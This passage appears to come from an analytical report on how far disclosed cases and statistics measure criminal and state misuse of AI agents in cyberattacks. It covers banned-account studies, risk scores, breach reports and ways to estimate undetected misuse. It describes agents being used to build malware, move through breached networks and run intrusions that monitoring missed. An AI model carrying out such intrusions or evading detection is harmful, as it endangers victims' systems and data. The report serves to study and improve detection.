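All of these proposals depend on someone having kept the records. The EU requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but does not specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records. Anthropic normally keeps customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. If a customer's agent had carried out the same breach without triggering an alert, Anthropic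 would probably have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it.

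## How much do the disclosed cases tell us about how common the misuse is?

The disclosed cases prove that spies, criminals and activists misuse AI agents, but we can't tell from them how often it happens. The largest public dataset, from a June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over one year. That is far more than the case studies cover, but Anthropic did not design the study to measure how common misuse is.

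### What the banned accounts did

Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators found the accounts. The company summarized each account's activity, picked out the attack techniques in the summary and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

| What the account holders did | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Used Claude Code | 80% |
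| Developed attack capabilities, usually malware | 69% |
| Collected data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Used Claude to move from machine to machine in a breached network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use AI to prepare for attacks, and that few use it to make decisions inside a victim's network. But these percentages, including the 6.5 percent, also depend partly on how early Anthropic bans accounts. If Anthropic closes an account while its owner is still writing malware, the owner can't go on to use Claude inside a network. Some attackers may also have prepared with Claude and then broken in with another company's model.

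The figure for Claude Code may be too high as an estimate for all misuse. Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail to match to the catalogue. This could have favoured Claude Code users, because an agent's session contains the commands it ran and their results, which gives Anthropic more to study than a request to a chatbot for a piece of code. People who used only the chat service, only the API or only coding tools had similar risk scores, so the Claude Code users were no more dangerous than the others.

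The study also can't show how many accounts attacked software interfaces, because MITRE ATT&CK has no single category for that. Downloading customer records through an API with a stolen key might count as using a valid account, automated data theft, or both. Techniques for manipulating cloud systems, which people largely control through APIs, were rare in the data, although they are common in real attacks.

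### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or potential impact is. Anthropic sorts the totals into low, medium, high and critical risk.

The traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, including those that have not yet harmed anyone. In an invented example where each part is scored from 0 to 10, an account might get 8 for threat because the user has clear criminal intent, 8 for the model's contribution because the user built working malware with Claude, and 0 for impact because investigators found no victim.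 Adding these scores gives 16 out of 30, while multiplying them gives 0.

Adding is a reasonable way to decide which accounts to investigate first. But it also lets an account reach medium risk or above without having attacked anyone, so the share of accounts at those levels is not the share that broke into something. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

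#### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across the study, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the way its agent chained the techniques. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for this chaining, so a person who tries thirty techniques in separate conversations would look the same in the catalogue as an agent that uses the same thirty to get from a first scan to a stolen database.

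This explanation is plausible, but the score doesn't prove it. A suspected state group that broke into government bodies and critical infrastructure would have scored highly for threat and impact even if its staff had typed every command. The agent's independence would mainly have raised the third part of the score, the model's contribution. Separate figures for the three parts would show how much the agent added to the total.

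A similar problem affects the finding that moving through a breached network is the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But Anthropic's scoring gives such techniques the most weight, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Anthropic tested for this kind of circularity with technical skill, and removing skill from the score barely changed the ranking.

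### Did the number of dangerous accounts rise?

Between the first and second halves of the study year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. Guru and colleagues include this in their finding that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. But the share could rise even if the number of these accounts fell. The table shows how many accounts the two percentages would represent under three hypothetical splits of the 832 accounts between the half-years.

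| Accounts in first half | Accounts in second half | Medium risk or above, first half | Medium risk or above, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | 416 | 139 | 233 |
| 521 | 311 | 175 | 174 |
| 600 | 232 | 201 | 130 |

If the first half contained more than about 521 of the accounts, the number of riskier accounts fell. That may be unlikely, because Anthropic was improving its detection and probably caught more people as the year went on. But then the number would have risen partly because detection improved.

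The number of accounts in a given month also depends on how far Anthropic's investigations have progressed. The telecoms company Verizon used the first 11 months of the same data in its annual report on data breaches. Those months included 793 actors, according to *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* (jcmunera, 2026). The twelfth month added only 39, about half the earlier monthly average of 72. This is more likely because Anthropic had not finished investigating the newest accounts than because attackers lost interest.

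Better detection could also have raised the share of risky accounts, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The additive score makes this more likely, because an account gains points for impact when an investigator discovers that its malware reached a victim, even though its owner did nothing new. Anthropic could have found more evidence about each account in the second half of the year and given higher scores for the same behaviour.

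The techniques changed much less than the scores, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. Developing attack capabilities became 12 percent less common, while finding out which accounts exist on a system became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent. These changes support Anthropic's view that attackers are moving from preparation towards work inside victims' networks. But they are small for a year in which the typical account went from low to medium risk. Many accounts may have had scores close to the boundary, so that a small general increase moved a lot of them across it.

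Counting banned accounts could also overstate or understate the number of people involved. GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts, while a reseller may put hundreds of customers through a single account.

### How ten cases could mean 100 operations or 2,000

Anthropic's case studies have passed through more selection than the 832 accounts. Anthropic picked the cases in its September 2026 report because they were unusual, and it had to detect them before it could pick them. The number of published cases therefore depends on three things:

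**published cases = operations × share detected × share of those published**

Two imaginary AI developers each publish ten cases in a year. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that misuse its models | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share detected | 50% | 5% |
| Operations detected | 50 | 100 |
| Share of those published | 20% | 10% |
| Cases published | 10 | 10 |

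Developer B has twenty times as much misuse as Developer A, but their reports look equally worrying. Also publishing the number of operations each developer detected would help little, because readers would see 50 for Developer A and 100 for Developer B and might think that B had only twice as much misuse. Most of the difference is in the operations that each developer missed, which neither can count directly.

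Trends are just as hard to interpret. If Developer B improved its detection rate from 5 to 10 percent and changed nothing else, it would publish 20 cases the next year with no increase in misuse. If half of its attackers switched to downloaded models, which no developer monitors, the developer would publish half as many cases while the attacks continued. A developer's reports may increase because misuse has grown, its investigators have improved or it has become more willing to publish.

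The number of operations also depends on how investigators group the people involved. Anthropic counts the GTG-50014 criminals as one operation, but another company might have counted each of them separately.

The detected and published cases are also not a random sample. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and a more careful operator with the same program might still be unknown. Among detected cases, unusual ones are more likely to be published. Judging by the 832 accounts, the typical banned user wanted help writing malware, but the September report describes the theft of hundreds of thousands of records.

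### What breach investigators can see

Companies that investigate break-ins start with the victim, so they can also find attacks that used downloaded models. But they have to decide whether AI was involved, often from records of calls that a person or an ordinary script could have made.

#### Verizon

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) is one of the best-known sources of breach statistics. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, which put flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time, and AI is shortening attacks from months to hours. The 31 percent covers attacks with and without AI, so it does not measure AI misuse.

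The change in ranking isn't clear evidence of AI use either. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant has found exploits to be the most common way for attackers to get in for six years running, starting well before criminals had capable agents. The two companies work with different sets of breaches, so a change that looks new in one set may have appeared earlier in the other.

Verizon's direct evidence of how attackers use AI came from accounts that Anthropic had banned, so its report and Anthropic's study don't independently confirm each other. In News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026), Verizon describes AI's main effect as "currently operational", meaning that AI helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. Verizon adds that this judgement might already be out of date.

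"AI-related" also covers more than misuse by attackers, because a company can lose data without being attacked if its employees give that data to AI tools. Verizon found that employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval had tripled to 45 percent, and some of them gave those tools source code.

#### Mandiant

Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. He says the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures, and he does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

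Mandiant found some attackers using AI on victims' systems. For example, one credential-stealing program checked whether a computer had AI tools installed, then used them to search for configuration files. This is strong evidence because investigators can examine the program. But GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on a separate machine, so it left no such program on its victims' systems for investigators to examine.

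Kutscher's conclusion doesn't contradict Anthropic's case studies, because a human failure can make an AI-run intrusion possible. GTG-50014's agents, for example, worked from a carelessly exposed credential, so Mandiant could correctly have blamed the breach on human failure even though AI agents ran it. The 2025 investigations also came before most of the agent attacks that Anthropic and Google have disclosed.

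Investigators can't safely infer from an attack's speed that an AI agent carried it out. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so the second group can start at once.

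Breach statistics also arrive late. The median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone undetected for 122 days. At that rate, victims will not discover many of the intrusions from late 2026 until 2027, and annual reports will include them even later.

#### CrowdStrike

News Times quotes a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that "AI-enabled adversaries increased attacks by 89 per cent" in 2025. The figure covers attacks by groups that use AI, so it may include attacks in which AI played little part. It could also rise without any additional attacks if CrowdStrike learned that more of the groups it already knew were using AI.

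Suppose ten groups use AI, and each carries out ten attacks a year. In the first year, CrowdStrike knows that five of them use AI, so it counts 50 attacks by AI-enabled groups. By the second year, it knows about nine and counts 90. The count rises by 80 percent, although the groups carried out 100 attacks each year. These numbers are invented, and CrowdStrike may have avoided the problem by following a fixed set of groups.

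CrowdStrike has better evidence in some cases. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), its analyst Eric Loui describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Loui could describe what the attacker told the model, so CrowdStrike had apparently seen the instructions and did not have to guess the agent's role from the speed of the attack. He says the company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents, but that doesn't show how many attacks those groups carry out using agents.

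### Britain's "marked rise"

Government agencies can collect reports from victims across a whole country. In late 2026, Britain's NCSC warned of a future increase and, within about two months, reported one.

- **September 22:** Software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.
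- **November 3:** The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws, as Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported.
- **November 24:** NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) announced the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it dated from September.

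These statements can all be true. Victims may have taken weeks to report what happened to them in September. Attackers may have used agents for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. Defenders may also have got better at recognising agents, since the FBI had warned about the ARTEX attack framework and Google had issued guidance on such tools.

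Neither Johnson nor Martin reports the number of incidents, which would help to choose between these explanations. A "marked" increase could be from 5 incidents to 20 or from 500 to 2,000.

The agency has a fairly good way to tell whether AI was involved. Martin reports that its statement concerns incidents in which attackers used public attack frameworks, mainly ARTEX, and that it named five others. Because these frameworks are noisy, victims can identify AI use from more specific evidence than an attack's speed. This method will miss attackers who build their own quieter agents.

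This also limits what we can conclude from the NCSC's view that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, because the agency mostly hears about attacks that somebody noticed. If those tend to be noisy attacks on neglected systems, basic precautions will look very effective. The advice is still sound, because many organisations have neglected systems, but following it may not prevent attacks that nobody has detected.

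The NCSC also produces broader assessments, which combine classified intelligence with material from industry, academics and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). Intelligence agencies may learn about an operation from the attackers' side, which neither the victim nor the AI developer can do. But outsiders can't check the classified evidence or find out how many cases it covers.

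Otto reports that Google's count of exploited zero-days doubled from 11 per month earlier in 2026 to 22 in August. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British experts' view that exploitation had not risen, because Google was counting flaws rather than attacks, and attackers may use one flaw against a single ministry or against thousands of companies. One unusually high month is also weak evidence of a trend.

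### The same case in several places

Public databases of AI incidents are useful for finding examples, but they can't measure how common misuse is. The AI Incident Database, for instance, relies mainly on news reports. It usually includes an operation only after a developer, a victim or a researcher has made it public, so it has the same gaps as the public reports.

Counting sources can also make one investigation look like several. GTG-1002, for example, appears in congressional testimony, the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, the 2026 study and press coverage, but all of these depend on what Anthropic found.

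The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI in their operations. It left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish. Later cases strengthen the evidence that attackers use agents, but they are weaker evidence about scale, since investigators rarely know whether the same people would have attacked the same targets without AI.

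### Data that would permit an estimate

AI developers could start by publishing how many accounts they ban for cyber misuse each month, how many separate operations those accounts belong to, and how many active accounts they have in total. Readers could use the total to tell whether misuse was growing faster than the service. Developers would also need to explain how they count operations and say when they change their detection methods, because readers could otherwise mistake better detection for more misuse.

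The share of misuse that developers miss is harder to measure, but a developer could estimate it by hiring security professionals to run simulated attacks through ordinary-looking accounts without telling its investigators. If the investigators caught 30 of 100 attacks, the detection rate would be roughly 30 percent. Real attackers might be more or less careful than the testers, so the developer would have to repeat the test with different methods.

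Two organisations could also estimate the total number of operations by comparing the cases each has found independently. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose that, in one year, Anthropic finds 60 operations that used Claude and breach investigators find 40, with 12 on both lists. Anthropic has then found 12 of the investigators' 40, or 30 percent. If it found the same share of all operations that used Claude, there were about 200.

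These numbers are invented. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Noisy attacks are easier for everyone to find, so the lists would probably overlap more than the method assumes, and the estimate would be too low. Tips between the organisations would have the same effect. The investigators would also need to know that the attacker used Claude, which they often can't tell from a victim's records.

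None of this would cover models that attackers run themselves, so for those researchers would have to start from breaches. An agency could take a random sample of reported breaches and have investigators apply the same test for AI involvement to each, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. If they found clear signs of an agent in 30 of 300 breaches, the share with such signs among all reported breaches would probably be between about 7 and 13 percent. That would be a minimum for the share involving agents, because investigators would answer "cannot tell" when an agent left no recognisable traces.
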